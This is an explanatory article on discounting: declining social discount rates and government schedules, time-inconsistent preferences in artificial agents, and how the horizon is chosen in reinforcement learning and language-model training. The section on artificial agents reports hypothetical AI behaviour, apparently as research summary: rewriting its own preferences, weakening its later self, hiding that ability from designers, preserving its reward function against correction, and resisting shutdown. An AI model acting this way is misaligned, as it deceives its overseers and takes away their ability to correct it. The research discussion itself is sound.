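The example shows how this removes the conflict. Suppose η = 1 and people adjust their saving as soon as they learn the rate. They then consume the same amount today at either rate, but by the Ramsey rule their consumption grows 6 percentage points a year faster at 7% than at 1%. After 100 years at 7% they are about 403 times richer than they would have been at 1%, and each pound is worth 1/403 as much to them. The £1,097 they would have gained in the market is worth the same to them as £2.72 would be in the poorer world. A project with payoff B breaks even when the average of B and B/403 is £2.72, so B is £5.42,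 the same as in Weitzman's calculation.

If η is not 1, what people consume today depends on the rate, so Weitzman's probabilities need an adjustment. The two methods still agree. The certainty-equivalent rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate, provided the differences in returns are permanent.

### Persistent uncertainty about growth

The Ramsey rule also leads to declining rates without any averaging of interest rates. An extra pound is worth most to future people if growth has been slow and they are relatively poor. Gluzberg and Katz give the version of the rule that takes this into account, where E stands for the average over possible futures:

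r(t) = δ − (1/t) × ln E[(c_t/c₀)^(−η)]

If each year's growth is independent of the others and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the discount rate is δ + ηg − η²σ²/2 at every horizon. This kind of uncertainty therefore lowers the rate but doesn't make it decline with time. With η = 1.25 and σ = 2%, it lowers the rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

Persistent uncertainty about growth has a much larger effect. Suppose growth will be either 0.5% or 2.5% a year forever, with equal odds, and δ = 0.5%. The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.1% if growth is slow and 3.6% if it is fast. The marginal certainty-equivalent rate starts at 2.4% and falls to 1.3% after 100 years. If a new coin toss decided growth each year, the discount rate would stay at 2.4%.

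Freeman and Groom tested this argument on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. In the standard models, growth was neither variable nor persistent enough to make the rate decline much. They found a strong decline only when they allowed for the possibility that the economy enters a different growth regime and stays there. They estimate that the risk-free rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and declines little after that.

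An expected slowdown in growth lowers the discount rate even without uncertainty. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With η = 1.25, that would lower the rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Gluzberg and Katz model a world in which natural limits eventually stop consumption from growing. The growth term then disappears and the discount rate falls towards δ. They estimate that this effect could start to dominate about 100 years from now.

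Some things hold or gain value for later generations as the economy grows. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, conclude that greater wealth may strengthen the case for preserving the natural environment. Freeman and Groom would account for this by raising the future price of such benefits and leaving the discount rate unchanged. This can have much the same effect as lowering the rate, because a benefit whose price rises by 2% a year, discounted at 3.5%, has about the same present value as one with a constant price discounted at 1.5%.

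### Groups whose members disagree

People may also disagree about δ for ethical reasons that data cannot settle. Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner argued in 2014 that a society should then combine its members' rates instead of picking one. They proved that if it does so efficiently, the combined rate declines over time towards the rate of the most patient member.

Suppose two people, one with a δ of 1% and the other with a δ of 7%, share a constant income, their interests count equally, and η = 1. The efficient arrangement lets the impatient person consume earlier and the patient person later. After 50 years, the patient person consumes 95% of the income. The pair's combined rate is the average of their rates, weighted by what each consumes, so it falls from 4% at the start to 1.3% after 50 years. These are the same marginal rates as in Weitzman's example.

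Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied groups whose members must all share the same outcome, such as a town that builds a park. If the group adds up its members' discounted benefits, its discount factor is the average of theirs. This is Weitzman's formula for A(t), with shares of the population in place of probabilities. In their laboratory experiment, published in 2014, participants chose payment streams for other people who differed in patience. About three quarters of the participants put extra weight on the present, as people with a declining discount rate would, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

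Jackson and Yariv later proved a more general result about groups whose members discount at different constant rates. Any method of combining the members' preferences that respects unanimous agreement and doesn't let one member decide everything is time-inconsistent, so the group may abandon a plan it once judged best. Someone who is unsure of the true rate can learn it and then discount at that constant rate, but members of a group can go on disagreeing indefinitely.

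Dong and colleagues call the very long-run result "a dictatorship of the patient". For example, if 5% of people don't discount at all, the average discount factor never falls below 0.05, however impatient the other 95% are. Dong and colleagues' formula for this case leaves out the effect because it averages discount rates instead of discount factors. They avoid the problem in their main estimates by doing the calculation separately for each person.

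### Effects on the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas affects the climate for centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of emissions in 2020 at $120 per tonne with an initial rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. In all three cases, uncertainty about growth made the rate decline over time.

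Dong and colleagues separate the effect of the decline from the effect of the starting rate. Replacing a constant rate with a gamma schedule that starts at the same level raises the social cost of carbon by 70% when they use the answers of Weitzman's economists, and by 117% when they use a representative sample of the world's population.

For their main estimate, they assigned a δ and an η to each of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the social cost of carbon that each person's preferences imply. The average was about $31 per tonne of carbon, 5.6 times the figure for a single person with average preferences. The median was only $7. A minority of patient people with very high figures pulled up the average.

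An average of $31 per tonne of carbon equals about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far below the American estimates. Dong and colleagues assume people become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer, and they find that the average person is more impatient than economists in rich countries. In one of their sensitivity tests, the average is 195 times the figure for average preferences. That test assumes warming is beneficial at first and harmful later, so impatient people mostly count the benefits and patient people mostly count the harm.

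The estimates also depend on how the researchers measured patience. The original survey asked people about private choices between today and a year from now. Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to match the views of about 200 economists on long-term public decisions. Any error in this conversion matters most for the most patient people, who have the greatest influence on the average.

### Government schedules

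Britain set the precedent for declining rates in 2003, when the Treasury included them in *The Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending. France adopted a declining schedule in 2005 and Norway in 2014. Norway's rate was 4% for the first 40 years, 3% until year 75 and 2% after that.

Britain changed its rules in 2026. The table compares HM Treasury's previous schedule with the one that Freeman and Groom recommended in June. "Social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparations, are those whose benefits are greatest in a disaster.

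| Years from now | Previous British rate | Recommended rate | Recommended rate for social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £1 million in 100 years | £51,000 | £78,000 | £339,000 |

Freeman and Groom based the new starting rate on slower growth (g = 1.5%), a higher η of 1.25 and a deduction of 0.5 percentage points for the risk of economic disasters. With δ at 0.5%, this gives 1.875%. They rounded it to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, international practice and a survey, then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which brought it to 3%. At a constant 3%, £1 million in 100 years would be worth £52,000 today, and the declining steps raise that value by about half.

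For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend that the government analyse people's welfare directly instead of relying on a standard rate. Over 200 years, an error of one percentage point in the rate changes the present value by a factor of about seven.

The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate as part of a plan to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It updated the Green Book on 28 October. The University of York (2026) reports that the starting rate is now 3% and that the government will review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

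In 2014, Cropper, Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered whether the United States government should follow Britain and France in using declining rates. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, moved in that direction in November 2023 by adopting a rate of 2% and allowing lower rates for effects in the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back its 2003 guidance, which tells agencies to report results at constant rates of both 3% and 7%. That guidance also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

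## What non-constant discounting does to an artificial agent

If an artificial agent discounts at a declining rate and measures delays from the current step each time it chooses, it may abandon a plan it once judged best, even though it has learned nothing new. An agent that foresees this has a reason to restrict or alter its later self.

### A preference that reverses

The best-known declining schedule is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), where k sets how impatient the agent is. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the discount rate at delay t as k/(1+kt), which falls as the delay grows. With k = 1, postponing an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but postponing a reward from step 100 to step 101 lowers its value by only about 1%.

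Suppose an agent with k = 1 can have a reward of 2 at step 5 or a reward of 3 at step 7.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 2 at step 5 | Value of 3 at step 7 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 | Later reward |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Step 4 | 1 | 0.75 | Earlier reward |
| Step 5 | 2 | 1 | Earlier reward |

The agent plans to wait for the later reward but then takes the earlier one. With a constant γ, it would prefer the later reward whenever γ² > 2/3, or γ above about 0.816. This condition is the same at every step, so its preference would never reverse.

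### Which discount functions keep an agent to its plans

Strotz (1956) asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether people who spread a fixed stock of goods over time will keep to the plan that looks best today. Under the best plan, an extra unit of goods has the same discounted benefit at every date. When people reconsider later, every remaining date is closer, so its discount weight has changed. The old plan is still best only if all the weights have changed in the same proportion, which Strotz showed requires a constant discount rate.

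The result concerns discounting by distance from the present. Strotz might place extra value on drinking champagne on 26 September, his birthday, but this causes no inconsistency because the date is equally special however far away it is.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the discount function change as the agent ages. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

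d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

The relative weights of any two future steps must never change, or the agent's preference between some pair of rewards would reverse. In the example, step 7 has 75% of the weight of step 5 when viewed from step 0, but only 33% once the agent reaches step 5. The agent therefore switches from preferring the later reward to preferring the earlier one whenever the later reward is between 1.33 and 3 times as large.

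If weights depend only on delay, a constant γ is the only discounting under which they all grow by the same factor as time passes. With each step, a reward takes on the weight that a reward one step nearer used to have, so the growth factor is the same for every reward only if each weight is a fixed multiple of the next. Britain's declining schedule of discount rates also counts years from each appraisal, so a government that reapplied it every year could change its mind about a project without learning anything new.

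Other kinds of discounting can be consistent if they use fixed dates. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 and none afterwards is consistent, but an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not. Lattimore and Hutter give an example where an agent can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the agent counts only the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits until the third step and collects 3/4.

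Many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs because few games have rewards like those in the example. They prove that an agent loses little if its weights are nearly consistent, so rounding errors in an ordinary γ do little harm.

### Procrastination in simulations

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that knew their environment exactly and planned by searching possible sequences of actions. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a chain that gave 1,000 after six moves in a row. Each run lasted 200 steps.

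| Discounting | What the agent did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ of 0.4 or less | Took the small reward every time | 792 |
| Constant γ of 0.6 or more | Went round the chain repeatedly | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1.8 | Always planned to start the chain at the next step, but never did | 792 |
| Power, with weight t^(−1.01) on step t | Took the small reward for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the chain | 15,412 |

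When the chain's reward is far off, postponing the chain by one step can seem to lose little value. For example, with k = 10 and a ten-step search, taking a reward of 4 now and starting the chain at the next step is worth about 20.5, while starting the chain now is worth about 19.8. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it never starts the chain.

The reported threshold of k = 1.8 is doubtful. Lamont and colleagues reported that the agent was far-sighted when k was above 1.8 and took only the small rewards when k was 1.8 or less, but in their formula a higher k means more impatience. If immediate rewards are not discounted, the formula produces procrastination in this task only when k is above about 8.

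Power discounting weights each reward by the step at which it arrives rather than by the delay before it, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The agent grows more patient with age but always keeps to its plans. Anyone who saw only its first 100 steps would have thought it myopic.

### Agents that foresee their own reversal

Strotz distinguishes people who don't notice their inconsistency, people who plan around it, and people who bind themselves in advance. Economists call people naive if they expect to follow their current plan and sophisticated if they correctly predict what they will do.

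Suppose the agent in the first example can also take 0.35 at step 0 and give up the later choice between 2 and 3.

| Agent | Choice at step 0 | What it receives | Value as judged at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the 0.35, planning to wait for the 3 | 2 at step 5 | 0.333 |
| Sophisticated, unable to commit | Takes the 0.35 | 0.35 at step 0 | 0.35 |
| Sophisticated, able to commit | Removes its later option to take the 2 | 3 at step 7 | 0.375 |

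The agent that can commit would accept a loss of up to 0.025 to do so. An agent with a constant γ never gains by removing one of its own options if no other agents are involved. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent can gain, because its later self acts like another agent with different preferences. An agent that foresees a preference reversal can therefore have a reason to reduce its own POWER.

Strotz gives everyday examples of commitment, such as Christmas savings clubs and his own choice to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were less uncertain, and uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep options open.

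*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes a path on which a sophisticated agent stops early because it expects its later self to take a shortcut. Deleting one late shortcut, or slightly increasing one late reward, makes the agent follow the best path and greatly increases its total reward.

For agents that can't commit, Lattimore and Hutter treat the choices as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player. They look for a policy under which no player gains by deviating at its own step. They prove that at least one such policy exists, but there may be several. In the example of the growing reward, one such policy is to collect on any odd step, and another is to collect on any even step. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) develops a learning method that searches for such policies.

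### Rewriting or weakening the later self

An artificial agent might be able to change its own preferences. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers a highly capable AI with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1. The AI could replace the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of steps since the change. Every future step would then keep the weight it had at the time of the change. If the AI did this at step 0 in the first example, then at step 5 it would still value the rewards at 0.333 and 0.375, and would wait for the reward of 3.

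This change also makes the agent more patient over time. At first, delaying a reward by one step halves its value. After 99 steps, the same delay reduces its value by only about 1%, as it would with γ = 0.99. Miller and Yampolskiy don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. An agent that looked impatient in testing could therefore become far-sighted without any further change to its preferences.

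Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that the agent could reduce its later self's intelligence, resources or access to information. The later self might then follow the old plan because it knew that its earlier self had been better at making decisions. Weakening the later self would be risky if it faced situations that the plan didn't cover. The agent might also leave its preferences alone, either because its designers had prevented it from changing them or because it didn't want people to discover that it could.

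These behaviours are possible but have not been observed. Miller and Yampolskiy expect that if an AI's preferences emerged unpredictably, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions produce inconsistent preferences. Their argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments for power-seeking, since training may strongly favour some discount functions over others.

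A change of goals can create the same motive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents that evaluate future outcomes with their current reward function, so they gain nothing by tampering with later ones. If people later change that function, the agent will pursue a different plan. An agent that takes this into account wants to preserve its current reward function, and so conflicts with people who want to correct it. An agent that doesn't foresee the change has no such motive, so better foresight can make an agent harder to correct.

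### Unknown risk and fixed preference

Hyperbolic discounting can also come from uncertainty about a constant risk, in which case the agent keeps to its plans. Peter Sozou published the derivation in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues restate it. Suppose an agent discounts only because it may not survive. A known hazard rate λ would give the constant discounting e^(−λt). If the agent instead believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving for a time t is

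∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt)

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 to infinity. This is Weitzman's averaging argument, with hazard rates in place of interest rates.

Survival is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived s steps should lower its average estimate of the hazard rate from k to k/(1+ks). Its chance of surviving another t steps is then (1+ks)/(1+k(s+t)). With k = 1, this changes the choice at step 5:

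| | Value of 2 at step 5 | Value of 3 at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent at step 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Agent with a fixed hyperbolic preference at step 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that updates its estimate of the risk at step 5 | 2 | 2.25 |

The updating agent waits, as it planned. It makes the same choices as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does after rewriting its preferences, because the two agents' weights differ only by a constant factor.

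Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs about survival by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if any discounting it does for other reasons is at a constant rate. Halevy adds that averaging over unknown discount rates, as Weitzman does, leads to inconsistent choices. The difference is that an agent learns about a hazard by surviving longer, but doesn't learn the right discount rate that way.

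For this reason, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model can't explain why people change their minds. Their example is someone who plans to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April but, when the day comes, puts it off until 15 April, when it will take eight. Under Sozou's model, they say, the person would become even more determined not to postpone. By Halevy's result, the comparison between two fixed dates should stay the same, though the person would become more patient about a delay of any given length from the present.

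Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which rewards may arrive early. A blackbird might wait by a blackberry bush instead of a raspberry bush because blackberries are more nourishing and could ripen ahead of time. If they haven't ripened after a while, an early harvest becomes less likely, so switching to the raspberries may be a sensible response to the evidence. The same instinct can mislead an animal when the timing of rewards differs from what its species usually faces.

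Choices made at a single time therefore can't show whether an agent will abandon its plans. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Either a fixed hyperbolic preference or an unknown risk could explain those answers. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to offer the same two payments again when the first is due. Halevy knew of no experiment on this pattern that had questioned people more than once.

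### Learning with several discount factors at once

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state from the reward that follows and γ times the value of the next state. This shortcut needs a constant γ. Fedus and colleagues got around the problem in 2019 by learning several value functions, each with its own γ, and adding them together with suitable weights. They used the identity

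1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. For k = 1, all the weights are equal, so hyperbolic discounting is a plain average over every possible γ. Many other discount functions are also averages of this kind. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) restates a theorem from 1928 that identifies them as the smooth functions whose successive derivatives alternate in sign.

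A computer can learn only finitely many value functions, so Fedus and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum. One neural network processed the agent's observations, and a small output layer for each γ estimated the value at that γ.

They first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, but the agent may die on the way. The hazard rate averages 0.05 per step but varies between episodes, and the agent can't observe it. The chance of surviving a 100-step path is about 17%, but an agent that treats 0.05 as the known rate would estimate it at 0.7%.

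The hyperbolic method estimated the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ tested. This advantage depended on knowing the distribution of risks. With k set to half its true value, the error rose to 0.814. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 for a single γ of 0.975.

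Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm of the time, and it improved results in 14 of the 19 Atari games they tested. They also trained a version that learned the same set of value functions but chose its actions using only one γ. This version did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from learning about several horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences. Atari games also have little of the uncertain risk that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

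In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) built an agent that learns ten value functions, with γ from 0.5 to 1, and uses a small network to weight them differently in each state. They trained it on three gridworld tasks in succession. When they tested single discount factors, the best effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items, 32 to 512 for reaching a goal, and 128 for a task that combined a distant, time-limited jackpot with small local rewards.

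In ten runs, the adaptive agent earned returns of 36 to 40 out of a possible 40 and always collected the jackpot, though it often missed some local rewards. In the third task, the network favoured one of the three best discount factors in only four runs. The researchers reset the exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed, so the agent didn't have to detect the changes entirely on its own.

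Samiei and colleagues train the weights to predict total undiscounted reward in the episode. That target is time consistent because it covers a fixed period. If the combined values matched it closely, the agent would have no reason to abandon its plans, even as its weights on the ten discount factors changed. It would also value late rewards in the episode as much as early ones, however low some of those discount factors were.

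### Averaging two levels of patience

A designer might try to make a moderately patient agent by averaging a short-sighted value function and a far-sighted one. Suppose the two functions evaluate the same policy, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, and are weighted equally. A reward at delay t then has the weight ½ × 0.9^t + ½ × 0.999^t. *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) lists such weighted sums of two exponentials among the functions that produce declining impatience.

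| Delay | Weight with γ = 0.9 | Weight with γ = 0.999 | Weight in the mixture | Value the mixture loses over one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 0.669 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.951 | 0.478 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.905 | 0.452 | 0.10% |

Beyond 100 steps, the relative weights of rewards are almost exactly the same under the mixture as under γ = 0.999. Averaging the two discount factors instead would give γ = 0.9495, which puts a weight of only 0.006 on a reward 100 steps away.

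The result also depends on whether the agent learns from its own survival. Suppose it can have 2 at step 100 or 3 at step 120:

| Design | Preference at step 0 | Preference at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with γ = 0.9495 | 2 | 2 |
| One agent with the fixed mixture | 3 | 2 |
| One agent that treats the two values of γ as possible survival rates and updates | 3 | 3 |
| Many agents, each with one of the two values of γ | Half prefer 2, half prefer 3 | The same as at step 0 |

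The agent with the fixed mixture plans like the patient agent but acts like the impatient one when the time comes. The updating agent plans patiently and acts patiently too, because after surviving 100 steps it is almost certain that the true survival rate is 0.999.

The following conclusions for designers are inferences from this arithmetic, not findings from trained agents. If the fixed mixture could commit at step 0, it would commit to waiting for the 3. Being able to commit would therefore give the patient part of the mixture more influence over the agent's behavior. Tests that offer only immediate rewards and short delays would also make the agent look much less patient than it is in its long-term plans.

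Giving a high discount factor less weight in the mixture postpones its influence but doesn't remove it. If γ = 0.999 has 1% of the weight and γ = 0.9 has the rest, γ = 0.999 still accounts for most of the weight on any reward more than 44 steps away, and for more than half of what the agent would give up to avoid shutdown. To limit how far ahead such an agent looks, a designer would have to leave high discount factors out of the mixture.

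## How engineers choose the horizon and what it does to learning

Engineers usually care about an agent's total reward over a task, yet many train it with a γ below 1. They choose whatever value gives the best results, because γ affects how well an agent learns as well as what it learns to prefer. The γ in the training code can therefore differ from the γ that describes what the engineers want.

### Noise and bias

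An agent that learns by trial and error judges an action by the returns that follow it. Suppose the rewards at different steps are independent and each has a variance of 1. The discounted return then has a variance of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. If one action immediately earns 1 more than another, that advantage doesn't depend on γ, but the agent needs roughly ten times as many attempts to detect it each time the effective horizon grows tenfold.

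A low γ reduces this noise but biases the agent towards near rewards. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, one path gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A myopic agent and a very patient one both take the 10. An agent with γ = 0.5 takes the second path, because it gives too little weight to the loss at the end.

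*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) tested this trade-off with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate values. The agents controlled simulated robots for up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers scored them by undiscounted reward, so in theory the critic should use γ = 1. The best of the five values tested, from 0.95 to 1, was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually made performance worse.

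Noise didn't fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra samples of what could happen after each state, which should have made its estimates more reliable. This greatly reduced performance in four of six tasks with γ = 1, but caused no such general decline with γ = 0.99. They suggest that a neural network has more trouble finding features that predict reward over a long horizon.

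### Fewer policies to overfit

An earlier explanation for the success of low discount factors concerns agents that plan with too little data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied an agent that estimates from experience where each action leads, then computes the policy that would be optimal if its estimates were right. With few observations, some actions look good by chance, and the agent can overfit, meaning that it chooses a policy that exploits errors in its estimates.

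Jiang and colleagues showed that γ controls how many policies the agent could choose. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that are optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because only immediate rewards matter. The number never falls as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state.

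They also proved a bound on how much value the agent can lose by planning with γ when the true discount factor is γ_e. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss is at most

[1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_e. The second term measures the risk of overfitting. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ tends to lie between 0 and γ_e and to rise with more data. The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss of 90, even though no policy can be worth more than 100.

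The researchers then generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged policies with γ_e = 0.99. The agent learned from between 5 and 50 runs of ten steps each. On average, the best γ for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Planning with an effective horizon of less than three steps therefore gave the best results, even though the researchers judged policies with an effective horizon of 100 steps. However, these environments suit a short horizon because each action leads at random to one of five states, so its influence on the agent's later states fades quickly.

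Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a lower γ works inside a common learning rule. The rule moves the estimated value of a state, V(s), towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Using γ instead of the true γ_e produces exactly the same estimates as using γ_e with an added penalty of

(γ_e − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

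once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is thus like adding a penalty of 0.05 × V(s)². Penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise.

In small gridworlds, a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all states about equally, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another. An ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well, so engineers may be able to reduce overfitting without making the agent short-sighted.

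Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on limited experience and scored them by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. Neither regularisation method was better on every robot.

### Tasks that pay off late

Some tasks need a long horizon because the important rewards come late. When Samiei and colleagues scattered the items in their collecting task more widely, the best effective horizon rose from 16 steps to 32. It also grew when there were fewer items to find.

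OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent from 2019, needed a much longer horizon. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that they raised the effective horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* explains that the high γ was meant to favour destroying towers and winning the game over short-term gains such as kills.

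| Effective horizon | γ | Weight on a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 0.004% |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 3.6% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 19% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 49% |

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They also trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the game and the code. Its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the increase to 840 seconds was not necessary for that level of skill.

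OpenAI Five's style of play changed during training too. At first it preferred large early fights to accumulating resources, but later it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. One might expect a longer horizon to cause this kind of change, but the agent was improving in many other ways at the same time, and its reward function directly rewarded collecting resources.

More recent agents often have a horizon matched to the task. XQCfD (2026), for example, derives its horizon from the episode length. Other agents, such as those of Samiei and colleagues and of Fedus and colleagues, learn with several discount factors at once.

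### Language models usually don't discount

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each token, a word or part of a word, as one action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The only reward comes with the last token, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026). A response ends when the model produces an end marker or, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds, when the text reaches a maximum length. The total reward is therefore finite without discounting, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1.

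The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a further reason, which is that the reward measures the quality of the whole response. Discounting would favour short responses. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would shrink to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 after 5,000. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* suggests that a γ slightly below 1 could be a simple way to discourage long responses, but notes that few researchers have explored this. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* is an exception.

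With γ = 1, the length of the episode sets the horizon. The first token of a 20,000-token response gets as much weight in the objective as the last, and nothing that happens after the response counts. The same training is myopic if the whole response is treated as a single action followed by a single reward. If developers extend the episode to a long task with many responses and uses of software tools, the final reward counts in full for the first response as well, so the horizon becomes much longer without any change to γ.

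### Discounting across attempts

Some developers do apply a discount from one response to the next. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model wrote a kernel, received the results of running it, and tried again. Each correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scored 0.

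The researchers first considered rewarding each attempt with its own score. This gave no credit to a poor kernel that led to a good one. Giving every attempt the best score in the series ignored what each had contributed. They settled on a discounted combination of the scores from the current attempt onwards. Suppose three attempts score 0, 0.8 and 1.8:

| Method | Reward for the first attempt |
|---|---|
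| Its own score | 0 |
| Best score in the series | 1.8 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.61 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.79 |

Baronio and colleagues compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, using either the sum of the discounted scores or the highest of them. The sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight attempts, although it did worse on the first attempt. With fewer attempts, the highest discounted score with γ = 0.8 did better. They judged each series of attempts by its best kernel, without discounting, so a low γ in training again gave better results on an undiscounted measure. They tested only two values and didn't establish why the lower one worked better.

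For the final model, Kevin, they used the sum with γ = 0.4 and four attempts per task. They compared Kevin with a model trained on single attempts, running 16 series of eight attempts at each task with both models. Both produced a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, but Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, while the other model's averaged 0.85 times. With only one attempt, the model trained on single attempts was slightly better. Training on a series of attempts therefore improved the results Kevin could get by revising its work.

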